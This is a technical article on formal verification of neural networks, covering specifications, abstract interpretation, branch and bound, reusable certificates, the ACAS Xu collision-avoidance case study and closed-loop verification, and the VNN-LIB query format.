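# Formal verification of neural networks: specifications written for systems and certificates that are reused

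## What a neural network verifier proves

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets a written requirement. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, traces the practice to a 1949 paper in which Alan Turing proved that a short routine for computing factorials always stops and gives the right answer. A neural network is also a program, although a training algorithm, not a person, chose its numbers. A neural network verifier takes a network and a precise claim about its behaviour, and tries to prove the claim for every input in some region. The region usually contains infinitely many inputs, so testing could never check them all.

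*Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2019) credits the first neural network verification method, which could handle one hidden layer, to a 2001 paper, and dates work on non-trivial networks to about 2017. A yearly competition has compared verification tools since 2020. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) defines each task in the competition as a network, a specification and a time limit. Without the time limit, the task is a query about whether the network meets the specification.

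### Networks and specifications

Much of this work concerns feed-forward networks with ReLU activations. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) defines a layer as a weight matrix A, a bias vector b and an activation function f, which together turn an input vector x into f(Ax + b). A feed-forward network is a chain of such layers with no loops. ReLU is the function max(z, 0), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A neuron is active if its weighted sum is positive; otherwise it is inactive and outputs zero. For any fixed choice of active neurons, the whole network is a single linear function, which is easy to analyse, but the number of possible choices makes verification difficult.

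Bollig describes two tiny networks, each with two inputs, three hidden neurons and one output. The weights of the first are all 1, −1 or 0, and one can show with a line of algebra that it computes the larger of its two inputs. The second has weights such as 0.33 and 1.13. It outputs 3.049 for the inputs (3, 2), 9.026 for (4, 9) and 92.79 for (4, 93), all close to the maximum. Testing examples, even three million of them, can't establish how far the output strays from the maximum over all inputs between 0 and 100.

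To ask such a question formally, someone has to write a specification, which consists of a precondition on the network's inputs and a postcondition on its outputs. The specification holds if every input that satisfies the precondition leads to an output that satisfies the postcondition. An input that violates the specification is a counterexample.

Nobody can write down the specification people would most like to verify, that the network recognises cats. Bollig points out that anyone who could define in a formula which pictures show a cat would probably not need the network. Researchers therefore specify parts of good behaviour, for example that a predicted house price should not fall when the floor area grows, or that a loan decision should not change when only the applicant's gender does.

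The most popular fragment is local robustness. Take an image a that belongs to class c, and a small number ε. The precondition admits every image x in which no pixel differs from the same pixel of a by more than ε. In symbols this is ‖x − a‖∞ ≤ ε, where the maximum norm ‖·‖∞ is the largest difference in any one coordinate. The postcondition is that the network's score for c exceeds its score for every other class, or

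f_c(x) − f_i(x) > 0 for every class i other than c.

The smallest of these differences is the margin, and the query is whether the margin stays positive over the whole region. Bunel and colleagues show that this reduction works generally. They encode conditions joined by "and" and "or" as extra layers of the network, so a verifier only has to find the sign of the minimum of a single output.

### Why a failed attack proves nothing

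Bunel and colleagues quote Edsger Dijkstra's remark that "testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs". For neural networks, the toughest tests are adversarial attacks, which follow the network's gradients to search for a small change to the input that flips the classification. A successful attack settles the query by finding a counterexample, but a failed attack doesn't show that the rest of the region is free of them.

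In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) measured how many failures a strong attack misses. They could do this because, for some networks, their verifier determined for every test image whether an attack could succeed. On one classifier of handwritten digits, with ε = 0.4 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the attack found failures on 39.22% of images. The exact figure was 48.98%, so the attack missed failures on nearly one in ten of all images. This was the largest gap in their experiments. For a network of the same design trained and tested at ε = 0.1, the figures were 4.11% and 4.38%.

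In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) built networks to fool attacks. They trained 26 small networks to misclassify chosen points while classifying everything near those points correctly. Of these planted counterexamples, 206 survived both an attack with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each and a second suite of attacks. This shows that counterexamples can exist even when extensive attacks find none, but because the networks are artificial, it doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary networks.

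### Soundness and completeness

A verifier is sound if it never reports a false specification as proved. It is complete if it is sound and, given enough time, always either proves the specification or finds a counterexample. A sound but incomplete verifier may also answer "unknown", even when the specification is true.

A complete verifier may need a very long time to answer a query, since the problem is NP-complete. Tjeng and colleagues note that a complete verifier with a time limit behaves like an incomplete one, except that a longer limit lets it answer more queries. The distinction is also less sharp in practice because some incomplete methods, such as the one in *E-Globe* (2026), resolve nearly all of their test instances.

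A verifier must be sound, because a proof from an unsound tool is about as weak as the evidence from a failed attack. Even when a method is sound on paper, the code that implements it may not be. Zhou and colleagues ran leading verifiers on their planted counterexamples and found that three of them "proved" false specifications. Two of the three, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, relied on the same library, which assumed without checking that the windows of an average-pooling layer never overlap or leave gaps. On some networks where that assumption failed, both tools "verified" all the false specifications. The library's developers have since fixed it.

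The proof treats numbers as exact, but computers round them, so the network that runs differs slightly from the one in the proof. Ladner and colleagues concede that for counterexamples very close to the boundary, the verdict can depend on the software that executes the network. The competition therefore fixed one version of that software, which makes the verdicts reproducible but does not guarantee that they hold on other machines.

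### Boxes and zonotopes

A small example shows how both kinds of verifier work. The inputs x1 and x2 can each take any value in [0, 1]. Two hidden neurons compute h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2) and h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2), and the output is y = h1 − h2. The postcondition is y ≥ −0.5.

An incomplete verifier typically pushes the entire input region through the network, computing an abstract state at each layer. This is a simple shape that contains every value the layer can take on that region, and generally some values that it can't. The simplest shape is a box, with one interval per neuron. Here x1 + x2 lies in [0, 2], where ReLU changes nothing, so h1 lies in [0, 2]. The difference x1 − x2 lies in [−1, 1], and ReLU replaces the negative values with 0, so h2 lies in [0, 1]. The smallest y these intervals allow is 0 − 1 = −1 and the largest is 2 − 0 = 2. Because this range extends below −0.5, the verifier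 must return "unknown".

The property is still true. The network could output y = −1 only if h1 = 0 and h2 = 1 at once, but h1 is 0 only when both inputs are 0, and then h2 is also 0. The box misses this because it contains a separate interval for each of h1 and h2 and no information about the inputs they share. Albarghouthi gives the extreme case of a network that computes x − x, which is always zero. For x in [0, 1], boxes give the output range [−1, 1].

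One remedy is to split the square of inputs into quarters and run the boxes on each quarter. The lower bounds on y are then −0.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, which is just enough for the proof. This takes four runs with two inputs, but halving the range of each of the 784 pixels in a small greyscale image would take 2^784 runs.

The other remedy is a better shape. A zonotope expresses each value as a centre plus multiples of shared noise terms, each of which ranges over [−1, 1]. Write x1 = 0.5 + 0.5·e1 and x2 = 0.5 + 0.5·e2. The first neuron's input is never negative, so h1 = 1 + 0.5·e1 + 0.5·e2 exactly. The second neuron is unstable, meaning that its input can be negative or positive within the region, so that no single linear rule describes it. For an unstable neuron with input between l and u, Albarghouthi gives this rule: multiply the input by λ = u/(u − l), then add η + η·e3, where η = u(1 −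 λ)/2 and e3 is a fresh noise term. Geometrically, the rule encloses the bent graph of ReLU in a parallelogram. Here l = −1 and u = 1, so λ = 0.5 and η = 0.25, which gives

h2 = 0.25 + 0.25·e1 − 0.25·e2 + 0.25·e3

y = h1 − h2 = 0.75 + 0.25·e1 + 0.75·e2 − 0.25·e3.

Because h1 and h2 share e1, part of it cancels in the subtraction. The resulting output range, [−0.5, 2], proves the property with no margin. However, the parallelogram includes values of h2 as low as −0.5, which the box excluded and no ReLU can output. Like the box, the zonotope cannot prove the stronger property y ≥ −0.4.

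### Branch and bound

The error in this network comes from one unstable neuron, so a complete verifier splits the query into two cases according to the sign of that neuron's input.

- If x1 ≥ x2, the neuron is active and h2 = x1 − x2. Then y = (x1 + x2) − (x1 − x2) = 2·x2.
- If x1 < x2, the neuron is inactive and h2 = 0. Then y = x1 + x2.

Neither expression can be negative when both inputs lie in [0, 1], and every input falls under one of the two cases. So y is never negative, which proves the original property and stricter ones up to y ≥ 0. The proof needs the linear expressions as well as the split, because they let x1 cancel. With plain boxes, the first case still has h1 in [0, 2] and h2 in [0, 1], so the lower bound on y stays at −1.

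This procedure is branch and bound, which Bunel and colleagues turned into a general framework for networks. The verifier keeps a list of open cases and computes a lower bound on the margin in each. If the bound is positive, the case is closed. Otherwise the verifier looks for a real counterexample, and if it finds none, it splits the case again. The process ends because a network has finitely many neurons, and once every neuron's sign is fixed, the case is a linear problem.

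Li, Song and Li (2026) argue in *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* that the point where a loose bound fails is informative. In the earlier example, where the property is y ≥ −0.4, replacing the unstable ReLU with the straight line above it gives the bound y ≥ 0.5·x1 + 1.5·x2 − 0.5. This bound is lowest at x1 = x2 = 0, where it equals −0.5 and appears to violate the property. But the real network outputs 0 at that point, so the counterexample is spurious. It marks a place where the approximation is too loose.

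When many neurons are unstable, the verifier has to choose which to split first, and the neuron with the widest input range is not always the best choice. Li and colleagues give an example in which one neuron's input ranges over [−2, 18] and another's over [−4, 4]. At the spurious counterexample, the approximation overshoots the first neuron by 1.0 and the second by 2.0, so splitting the second removes twice as much error.

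These choices matter because k unstable neurons can produce up to 2^k cases, so the difficulty depends on the number of unstable neurons, not the total number. Tjeng and colleagues timed verification on two networks that classify digits. Both had the same architecture and 4,804 ReLUs, but they were trained by different methods. One had an average of 121 unstable neurons per query and took 3.5 seconds, while the other had 546 and took 136 seconds. For inputs with many dimensions, splitting on neurons also works much better than splitting the input region, according to *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022). α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, combines this kind of branch and bound with fast propagation of linear bounds.

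### What a proof leaves behind

When a verifier finishes a proof, it can produce a certificate, which is a record of all or part of the proof that someone can check or reuse. The two families of verifier produce different kinds of certificate.

For propagation, the certificate is the list of abstract states, layer by layer. In the example, it consists of the expressions for h1, h2 and y. Checking it means confirming that each layer maps its state into the next one and that the last state satisfies the postcondition. The later part of the certificate is also valid without the earlier part, because if every point in the state at some middle layer leads to an acceptable output, it does so whichever inputs produced it.

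For branch and bound, the certificate is a tree in which each fork splits on a neuron and each leaf has a bound. The example has one fork, x1 ≥ x2 or x1 < x2, and two leaves, each with the bound 0. A checker has to confirm that the cases cover every possibility and that each leaf's bound is correct. It doesn't have to repeat the search that decided where to fork, which can be most of the computation on a large query.

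Verifiers normally discard their work after each query and start the next one from scratch. Fischer, Sprecher and colleagues (2021), in *Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification*, consider an attacker who may change the pixels in any 2×2 patch of a 28×28 digit image. The patch fits in 27×27 positions, so the standard approach needs 729 proofs for one image and 72,900 for a hundred. All the queries about one image concern the same network, the same postcondition and nearly the same picture, so their proofs are likely to have something in common.

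The other reason is that networks change. Developers retrain them, round their weights to save memory and delete connections to save time. Every bound in a certificate is calculated from particular weights, so after any such change the old certificate proves nothing about the changed network. Suppose the output of the example becomes y = h1 − 1.1·h2. The property still holds, since the lowest value of y is now −0.1, at x1 = 1 and x2 = 0. But the zonotope's lower bound drops from −0.5 to −0.55, so the proof that barely worked before now fails. With a weight of 1.6 instead of 1.1, the property itself is false, because the same input gives −0.6. Nobody can tell these two cases apart from the old certificate alone. The fork at x1 ≥ x2 can still be reused, however. With the weight at 1.1, recomputing the bounds at the two leaves gives −0.1 and 0, which proves the property again without a new search.

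### The network and the system around it

Even a sound proof about exactly the right weights covers only one pass through the network, from input to output. People mostly care about how the whole system behaves. In Albarghouthi's example, a robot's controller must never output "right" when there is an obstacle to the right. Even if a verifier proves this for every state, the robot may still hit something because the obstacle moves or the wheels are still turning from the previous command. The camera may also put the obstacle in the wrong place, in which case the network responds correctly to inaccurate input.

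The robot and its network form a closed loop, in which each output changes the world and so changes the next input. "The robot never collides" is a system-level specification, a requirement on the whole loop over time. Bollig describes the typical requirement of this kind as one where a quantity that reaches a critical threshold must soon fall back below it. None of the queries above includes such a timing requirement. To get from the network's specification to the system-level one, someone has to model the sensors and the physics, and then show that the network's specification and the model together imply the system-level specification.

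Albarghouthi is among the researchers who think specification is harder than verification. His example is a neural network that steers aircraft away from each other. Researchers needed knowledge of collision avoidance to formulate the properties they chose to verify, and those properties still do not cover every scenario.

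## ACAS Xu: properties of the networks and safety of the aircraft

ACAS Xu is a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, part of the ACAS X family. That family is under development as a successor to TCAS, the warning system that all large commercial aircraft carry. Researchers trained small neural networks to imitate an early prototype of ACAS Xu, and these networks became one of the most popular test cases for verifiers.

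The system is carried by one aircraft, the ownship, and tracks one nearby aircraft, the intruder. Once a second it gives the ownship one of five advisories: "clear of conflict" (do nothing), a weak left or right turn at 1.5 degrees per second, or a strong left or right turn at 3 degrees per second.

### Why networks replaced a table

The designers of ACAS Xu did not write its rules by hand. They modelled encounters as a Markov decision process, in which each action leads to possible next situations with known probabilities, and let a computer work out a score for every advisory in every situation. Seven numbers describe a situation:

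- ρ, the distance to the intruder in feet
- θ, the direction of the intruder as seen from the ownship, where 0 is straight ahead
- ψ, the intruder's heading relative to the ownship's
- v_own and v_int, the two speeds in feet per second
- τ, the number of seconds until the aircraft are no longer separated vertically
- a_prev, the previous advisory

Even after thinning by a factor of 180, the resulting table has 120 million grid points with five scores each and takes up more than 2 gigabytes (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018, *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*). Certified avionics computers cannot hold that much, and certifying new hardware is slow and expensive. Julian and colleagues estimated that anything under 120 megabytes would fit.

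Their neural network needed 2.4 megabytes. It was hard to train because the order of the scores matters more than their values, and in many situations the two best advisories score almost the same, so a tiny error can change the advice. A network trained to minimise ordinary squared error reproduced the table's turn advisories only 72–74% of the time. Julian and colleagues then put a heavier penalty on errors that lowered the best advisory's score or raised another's, and agreement rose to 90–94%. In simulated encounters the network did better than the table on most measures of safety and efficiency, because it smooths over the jumps between grid points. But the network only approximates the table, so what engineers had established about the table does not automatically hold for the network.

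A single large network took longer to evaluate than the table, so the researchers used 45 small ones instead, one for each combination of the five possible previous advisories and nine values of τ. Each network takes the other five numbers as inputs and has six hidden layers of 50 ReLU neurons. It outputs a score for each of the five advisories, and the system chooses the advisory with the lowest score. The 45 networks together need less than 3 megabytes of memory.

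None of these networks is flight equipment. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes HCAS and VCAS, open-source networks for horizontal and vertical advisories, as proofs of concept inspired by early prototypes. It also states that a wrong advisory could steer the aircraft towards the intruder.

### Ten properties and the first proofs

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) gives ten specifications for the 45 networks. Each specification concerns a single decision, and the three below show their range. In them, y with a subscript is the score of an advisory, and COC stands for "clear of conflict".

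**Property 1.** If the intruder is far away and much slower than the ownship, the score for COC stays below a fixed threshold:

ρ ≥ 55947.691, v_own ≥ 1145 and v_int ≤ 60 imply y_COC ≤ 1500.

**Property 3.** If the intruder is straight ahead and flying towards the ownship, the network advises some turn:

If the intruder is between 1500 and 1800 feet away (1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800), almost directly ahead (−0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06) and heading toward the ownship (ψ ≥ 3.10), and the speeds in feet per second satisfy v_own ≥ 980 and v_int ≥ 960, then clear-of-conflict does not have the lowest score, meaning y_COC > min(y_WL, y_WR, y_SL, y_SR).

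The four scores on the right belong to the weak and strong turns. A ψ close to π means the aircraft point in opposite directions.

**Property 8.** If the vertical separation is large and the last advisory was a weak left turn, the network advises either another weak left turn or nothing:

If 0 ≤ ρ ≤ 60760, −π ≤ θ ≤ −0.75π, −0.1 ≤ ψ ≤ 0.1, 600 ≤ v_own ≤ 1200 and 600 ≤ v_int ≤ 1200, then either y_WL or y_COC is the lowest score.

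To check such properties, Katz and colleagues extended the simplex method, a standard procedure for solving systems of linear inequalities, to handle ReLUs. Their tool, Reluplex, searches for an input that violates the property. During the search, it lets a neuron's output differ from the ReLU of its input and corrects the mismatch later.

The example in the Reluplex paper has one input x, two hidden neurons ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), and an output y that is their sum. Reluplex checks whether y can lie between 0.5 and 1 when x lies between 0 and 1. It starts with every variable set to 0.

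1. The output is too low, so Reluplex raises y to 0.5.
2. Now y no longer equals the sum of the two neurons, so Reluplex raises the first neuron's output to 0.5.
3. That neuron now has input 0 and output 0.5, which is impossible for a ReLU. Reluplex raises its input to 0.5.
4. The neuron's input must equal x, so x becomes 0.5. The second neuron's input becomes −0.5 and its output stays at 0, as it should.

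Every condition now holds, and the answer is x = 0.5. The search did not have to split on whether a neuron was active. Reluplex splits on a neuron only after repairing it five times, and on the ACAS Xu networks, splitting on about a tenth of the neurons often settled all the others. Reluplex solved all eight simple test queries within a four-hour limit, while the commercial optimiser Gurobi solved three and no general-purpose logic solver solved more than two.

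The ten properties were much harder, as the 2017 results show:

| Property | What the network should do | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Distant, slow intruder: keep the COC score low | 45 | True for 41, timed out on 4 | 110 hours |
| 2 | Same situation: never rank COC worst | 36 | False for 35, true for 1 | 23 hours |
| 3 | Intruder ahead and approaching: turn | 42 | True | 7.8 hours |
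| 4 | Intruder ahead, flying away more slowly: turn | 42 | True | 3.5 hours |
| 5 | Intruder near, coming from the left: strong right | 1 | True | 5.4 hours |
| 6 | Intruder far enough away: COC | 1 | True | 50 hours |
| 7 | Large vertical separation: no strong turn | 1 | Timed out | – |
| 8 | Large vertical separation after weak left: weak left or COC | 1 | False | 11 hours |
| 9 | Intruder nearby after weak right: strong left | 1 | True | 28 hours |
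| 10 | Intruder far away: COC | 1 | True | 5.5 hours |

The two properties failed for different reasons. For property 8, the counterexample revealed a real defect in the network, which disagreed with the table it was supposed to imitate. Signs of this had already appeared in simulations, and the developers planned to retrain the network. For property 2, the specification was at fault. The networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advisory, so after a turn they may rank COC worst even when the intruder is far away. The researchers decided that this was acceptable, but following the specification would have meant rejecting 35 networks for it.

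Nine years later, these queries are easy. In the 2026 competition reported by Ladner and colleagues, the ten properties became 186 tasks because properties 1 to 4 were checked on all 45 networks. Each task had a limit of 116 seconds. Three tools, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT, solved every task, including property 7, and found 139 of the specifications true and 47 false. The first 45 tasks, which from their order appear to be property 1 on each network, took PyRAT about 73 seconds in total. In 2017, 41 of them took 110 hours. Some of that gain comes from hardware, since all three tools ran on graphics processors. Repeated proofs on these same networks can be faster still with IVAN, a tool that reuses an earlier search, as a later section describes.

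### What a true property leaves open

Property 3 requires the network to advise a turn when two aircraft are flying straight at each other, but if they are at the same altitude, they will nearly collide whatever it advises. The speeds in the property's precondition add up to at least 1,940 feet per second, and the distance is at most 1,800 feet, so the aircraft come within 500 feet of each other in less than 0.7 seconds. In that time, even a strong turn changes the ownship's heading by about two degrees and moves it sideways by about a dozen feet.

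Whether they stay apart depends on the advice during the minute before. Each advisory changes the ownship's heading and therefore what the network receives a second later. It also determines which of the 45 networks makes the next decision. Write s_k for the situation after k seconds, a_k for the advisory and F for the flight dynamics. The loop is then

a_k = the advisory with the lowest score in N(s_k), where a_(k−1) and τ_k select the network N

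s_(k+1) = F(s_k, a_k)

and the system-level specification is

if ρ_0 > 60760, then for every k, ρ_k ≥ 500 or τ_k > 0.

In words, two aircraft that start outside the system's range of 60,760 feet (ten nautical miles) never come within 500 feet of each other at the same altitude. All ten properties constrain the first line of the loop, and none includes F or more than one value of k.

### Searching backwards from a collision

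Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, set out to prove the system-level specification for the whole range of speeds and directions. They changed the usual approach by rounding the situation to a grid before passing it to the network, so that the network could receive only finitely many inputs, and by searching backwards from the collisions.

1. They cut the set of all near-collisions into small cells. With steps of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees, and with every possible last advisory, this gave 1,267,200 cells.
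2. For each cell, they computed where the aircraft must have been one second earlier, given the last advisory. With a fixed rate of turn the equations of motion are linear, so this step is exact.
3. The earlier region overlaps some squares of the rounding grid. They ran the network on each square and kept only those where it really gives the advisory assumed in step 2. They did this for all five networks that could have been in charge.
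4. If no squares remain, this route to the collision is impossible. If a remaining square lies entirely outside the system's range, a flight from a legitimate start to a near-collision exists. In all other cases, they returned to step 2 with the remaining squares.

This procedure only runs the networks and doesn't have to bound their outputs, so their size and layer types don't matter. It works because the input, unlike an image, has few dimensions.

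Rounding might have caused a collision found this way, so Bak and Tran replayed each one from the same starting point without rounding. If the original system avoided the collision, they made the grid finer and searched again. They prove that this process ends either with a proof for the rounded system or with a real counterexample for the original.

Finding real counterexamples took less than a minute. In one, the ownship flies at 140 feet per second and the intruder at 1,113. The network outputs a turn advisory as soon as the intruder comes into range, but the ownship is too slow to get out of the way, and 56 seconds later the aircraft are 309 feet apart. A longer range might prevent this.

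In another, more worrying case, the intruder approaches from behind at 1,100 feet per second, and the ownship has already cleared its path. The system then orders a turn that takes the ownship back into that path, and the aircraft pass within 254 feet. Without the system, there would have been no near-collision. Developers usually judge collision avoidance systems by comparing the number of near-collisions with and without them over many simulations, and a good average can hide cases like this one.

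In both encounters the aircraft are at the same altitude, so the system uses only the five networks for τ = 0. Katz and colleagues had proved properties 3 and 4 for all five.

In a third counterexample, the intruder is slow, at 390 feet per second, and the encounter lasts 159 seconds. Shortly before the end, the intruder passes directly behind the ownship, and θ jumps from −π to π. Both values describe the same direction, but they lie at opposite ends of the network's input range. The advice switches from weak left to strong right at that moment, and Bak and Tran consider the jump in θ a strong candidate for the cause of the near-collision.

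They then looked for conditions under which the system is safe. Most failures involved a slow ownship, so they restricted its speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. With a finer grid, they completed the proof in 32 minutes after checking 3.7 million cases, but it holds only for the rounded system. At 964 feet per second, they again found a real counterexample, in which the aircraft end up 498.5 feet apart, just under the 500-foot limit.

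Random simulation would have missed many of the near-collisions that the backward search found. Bak and Tran ran batches of 1.5 million random encounters, the number that developers had used to evaluate the original system. A batch contained about 17 near-collisions on average when both aircraft were at the same altitude, but only 0.07, or one in about 14 batches, when they started at different altitudes. Across 100 same-altitude batches, the fastest ownship in any near-collision flew at 452 feet per second, while the backward search found a near-collision with the ownship flying at 882 feet per second.

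The analysis assumes perfect sensors, an ownship that obeys every advisory instantly and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. The counterexamples are stronger evidence against the system because it fails even under these favorable conditions, but the proof for fast aircraft is weaker because real intruders turn. The model also checks for collisions only once a second, and two aircraft closing at 2,400 feet per second can cross the 1,000-foot danger zone in less than half a second. Bak and Tran note that standard methods could extend the analysis to continuous time.

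One could also build the rounding into the aircraft, so that the proof applies to the system that flies. Bak and Tran point out that such a system behaves like a large lookup table, but it would still fit into 3 megabytes.

### Following the loop forwards

Most tools for closed loops work forwards in time and don't round. They start with a set of possible states and alternate between two kinds of calculation:

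1. A network verifier bounds the commands that the controller could give over the current set of states.
2. A second program bounds the physical motion until the next command. It has to enclose every path that starts in the current set under any of those commands, which usually means enclosing the solutions of a differential equation.
3. The tool checks whether these paths touch an unsafe region. If they don't, the set at the end of the interval becomes the new set of states, and the tool returns to step 1.

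If the sets never touch the unsafe region, the system is safe for the period that the calculation covers. Contact with the region doesn't prove that the system is unsafe, because the sets also contain states that the system can't reach.

Any overestimate in the bounds from one round becomes part of the input to the next. For example, if a cart is at position x and a network computes the command u = −0.5·x, the new position is x + u, so the distance from the centre halves at each step. With interval bounds, if x lies in [−1, 1], then u lies in [−0.5, 0.5], and the computed range for x + u is [−1.5, 1.5]. After ten rounds the interval reaches from about −58 to 58, while the real cart is within 0.001 of the centre. As in the box proof in the previous section, the intervals don't record how u depends on x, but here the resulting error grows with each round.

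Better tools track how the command depends on the state. Suppose the verifier reports that u lies within 0.1 of −0.5·x. The new position then lies within 0.1 of 0.5·x, and starting from [−1, 1] the bounds shrink over three steps to ±0.6, ±0.4 and ±0.3. They never shrink below ±0.2, so a specification requiring the cart to come within 0.1 of the centre would remain unproved, although it is true.

This cart is an easy case because its dynamics pull states together, whereas many systems spread them apart. If a loop stretches distances by 10% per round and each round adds an error of only 0.01, the total error after 50 rounds is about 11.6. The network increases the error further, because a wider set of states leaves more neurons unstable, which loosens the bounds on the command.

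The usual remedy, as for a single pass through a network, is to split the initial set into small pieces. In a system like ACAS Xu, if the bounds on the scores overlap, more than one advisory is possible, and the tool also has to follow each of them. Before Bak and Tran, forward tools had analysed the ACAS Xu loop only for particular scenarios with small sets of starting positions.

### The 2026 competition for closed loops

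*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026), the eighth in a yearly series, compares four tools for verifying closed loops with neural network controllers. CROWN-Reach combines α,β-CROWN's linear bounds on the network with Taylor models (polynomials with an error interval) of the physics. JuliaReach combines Taylor models with zonotopes, CORA uses a curved generalisation of zonotopes, and immrax uses intervals and polytopes.

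The twelve benchmarks were the same as in 2025. A dash marks controllers whose size the competition report does not give.

| Benchmark | State variables | Hidden layers × neurons | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 5 × 20 | Verified by all four tools |
| TORA (cart with a rotating weight) | 4 | 3 × 20 in two of three controllers | Verified for all three controllers |
| Unicycle | 4 | 1 × 500 | Verified |
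| VerticalCAS | 3, plus the last advisory | 5 × 20 in each of nine networks | Verified for slow descents, violated for fast ones |
| Single pendulum | 2 | – | Verified by three tools |
| Double pendulum | 4 | – | Verified for one controller, violated for the other |
| Airplane | 12 | – | Violated |
| Attitude control | 6 | 3 × 64 | Verified |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 3 × 64 | Verified by two tools |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 2 × 256 | Unsolved |
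| Navigation around an obstacle | 4 | 2 × 64 | Verified for both controllers |
| CartPole | 4 | – | Verified only from a smaller initial set |

No controller has more than a thousand neurons, and Sasaki and colleagues note that verifiers can analyse much larger networks in isolation. Much of the difficulty here comes from the repeated interaction between the controller and the system it controls. CartPole has only four state variables, but its controller acts every 0.02 seconds and the specification covers ten seconds, so the controller acts 500 times. CORA could prove the specification only for an initial set with 40% of the original width in each dimension, which is less than 3% of the original volume. For the quadrotor, CORA took 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach had to split the initial set into 1,024 pieces and took almost an hour, and JuliaReach could prove the specification only for an initial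 set a hundred times narrower in each of six variables.

Spacecraft docking remained unsolved for a different reason, according to Sasaki and colleagues. Its specification, the only nonlinear one in the competition, is a speed limit that depends on the distance to the other spacecraft. Simulated flights look stable, but CORA's bounds on them grow rapidly over the 40 seconds. JuliaReach found a proof when it halved the range of initial speeds.

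Training can make a controller much easier to verify. The navigation benchmark has two controllers of the same size, one trained normally on single points and the other on whole sets of states. CORA took 412 seconds to verify the first and 2.3 seconds to verify the second. JuliaReach could verify only the second. A later section discusses ways to transfer safety from an old controller to a retrained one.

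The verdict can also depend on how the tool models the control loop. In most of the competition, the controller reads the state at fixed intervals and holds its command in between. The tool immrax instead models the controller as reacting continuously. The single pendulum violates its specification under that model, but the other three tools proved that it meets the specification when the controller reads the state at fixed intervals.

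VerticalCAS is the benchmark closest to ACAS Xu, with networks that issue climb and descend advisories to a pilot. The ownship starts about 130 feet above the intruder and is descending at one of four speeds. The specification requires it not to come within 100 feet of the intruder's altitude for the next ten seconds. The pilot may choose among several accelerations that comply with each advisory, but the tools could not handle every choice, so they were run under two simplifying assumptions. If the pilot always picks the middle acceleration, the specification holds at initial descent speeds of 19.5 and 22.5 feet per second and fails at 25.5 and 28.5. If the pilot always picks the one that brings the aircraft closer, it holds only at 19.5.

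The networks could not have prevented the failures at the two highest speeds. The strongest climb that the benchmark allows is a third of gravitational acceleration, and at that rate an aircraft descending at 25.5 feet per second drops another 30 feet before it levels off. If it starts 129 feet above the intruder, as the benchmark permits, it comes within the forbidden 100 feet whatever the network advises. It is also not about to collide, because the aircraft start 25 seconds away from losing their horizontal separation and still have 15 seconds left when the ten seconds are over.

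## VNN-LIB and Vehicle: languages for stating specifications

Proving the ten ACAS Xu properties does not prove that the aircraft stay apart. That proof needs the specifications of both the network and the system in a form that software can read. Two languages help with this. VNN-LIB is a standard format for questions to verifiers, and Vehicle connects those questions to proofs about whole systems.

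### The two files a verifier reads

A verifier normally takes two files, one containing the network in ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange) and the other containing the query in VNN-LIB. ONNX is an open format that records a network as a graph of operations, such as matrix multiplications and ReLUs, together with the trained weights. The *Marabou Tutorial* gives the basic command for Marabou, a successor to Reluplex, as the program's name followed by the names of these two files.

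VNN-LIB borrows its notation from SMT-LIB, an older standard for putting logical formulas to automatic solvers. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, define the current version. In the two-input example used earlier, both inputs lie between 0 and 1 and the output must be at least −0.5. The query looks like this:

```
(declare-network example
  (declare-input  X real [1,2])
  (declare-output Y real [1,1]))

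(assert (>= X[0,0] 0.0))
(assert (<= X[0,0] 1.0))
(assert (>= X[0,1] 0.0))
(assert (<= X[0,1] 1.0))
(assert (< Y[0,0] -0.5))
```

A complete file also begins with a line giving the language version. The shape [1,2] means one row of two numbers. Indices start at zero, so X[0,1] is the second input.

The last line asserts the opposite of the postcondition because a VNN-LIB query describes a counterexample. The verifier searches for an input that makes all the assertions true at once. If none exists, the verifier returns "unsatisfiable", which means the specification holds.

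### The faults of version 1.0

*Supporting Standardization of Neural Networks Verification with VNN-LIB and CoCoNet* (Demarchi, Guidotti and colleagues, 2023) described the first version. Its example is a cruise control network that reads a car's speed, its speed relative to the vehicle ahead and the distance between them, and outputs an acceleration between −3 and 1. The paper lists the permitted outputs alongside the permitted inputs. Under the rule above, a verifier given a file with those bounds would check whether the network ever outputs a permitted acceleration, which is nearly useless to know. The paper's explanation of the formula also mistakenly gives the range as −1 to 3, and no verifier could detect that error.

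Roy and colleagues object that version 1.0 never had a formal grammar, so the developers of different verifiers implemented incompatible variants. The 2023 description by Demarchi and colleagues shows how that can happen. It lets users number all the entries of an array in a single sequence. Demarchi and colleagues call this row-major order, meaning row by row, but their formula counts column by column. In an array with two rows and three columns, counting from zero, the second entry of the first row is number 1 by the text and number 2 by the formula. A verifier that follows the text and one that follows the formula could therefore read the same file and prove properties of different pixels.

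Version 1.0 also assumes a single network with one input array and one output array. To compare two networks, people had to merge the ONNX files. The file they verified then differed from the files that would run, and the verifier could not share bounds between two copies of the same network.

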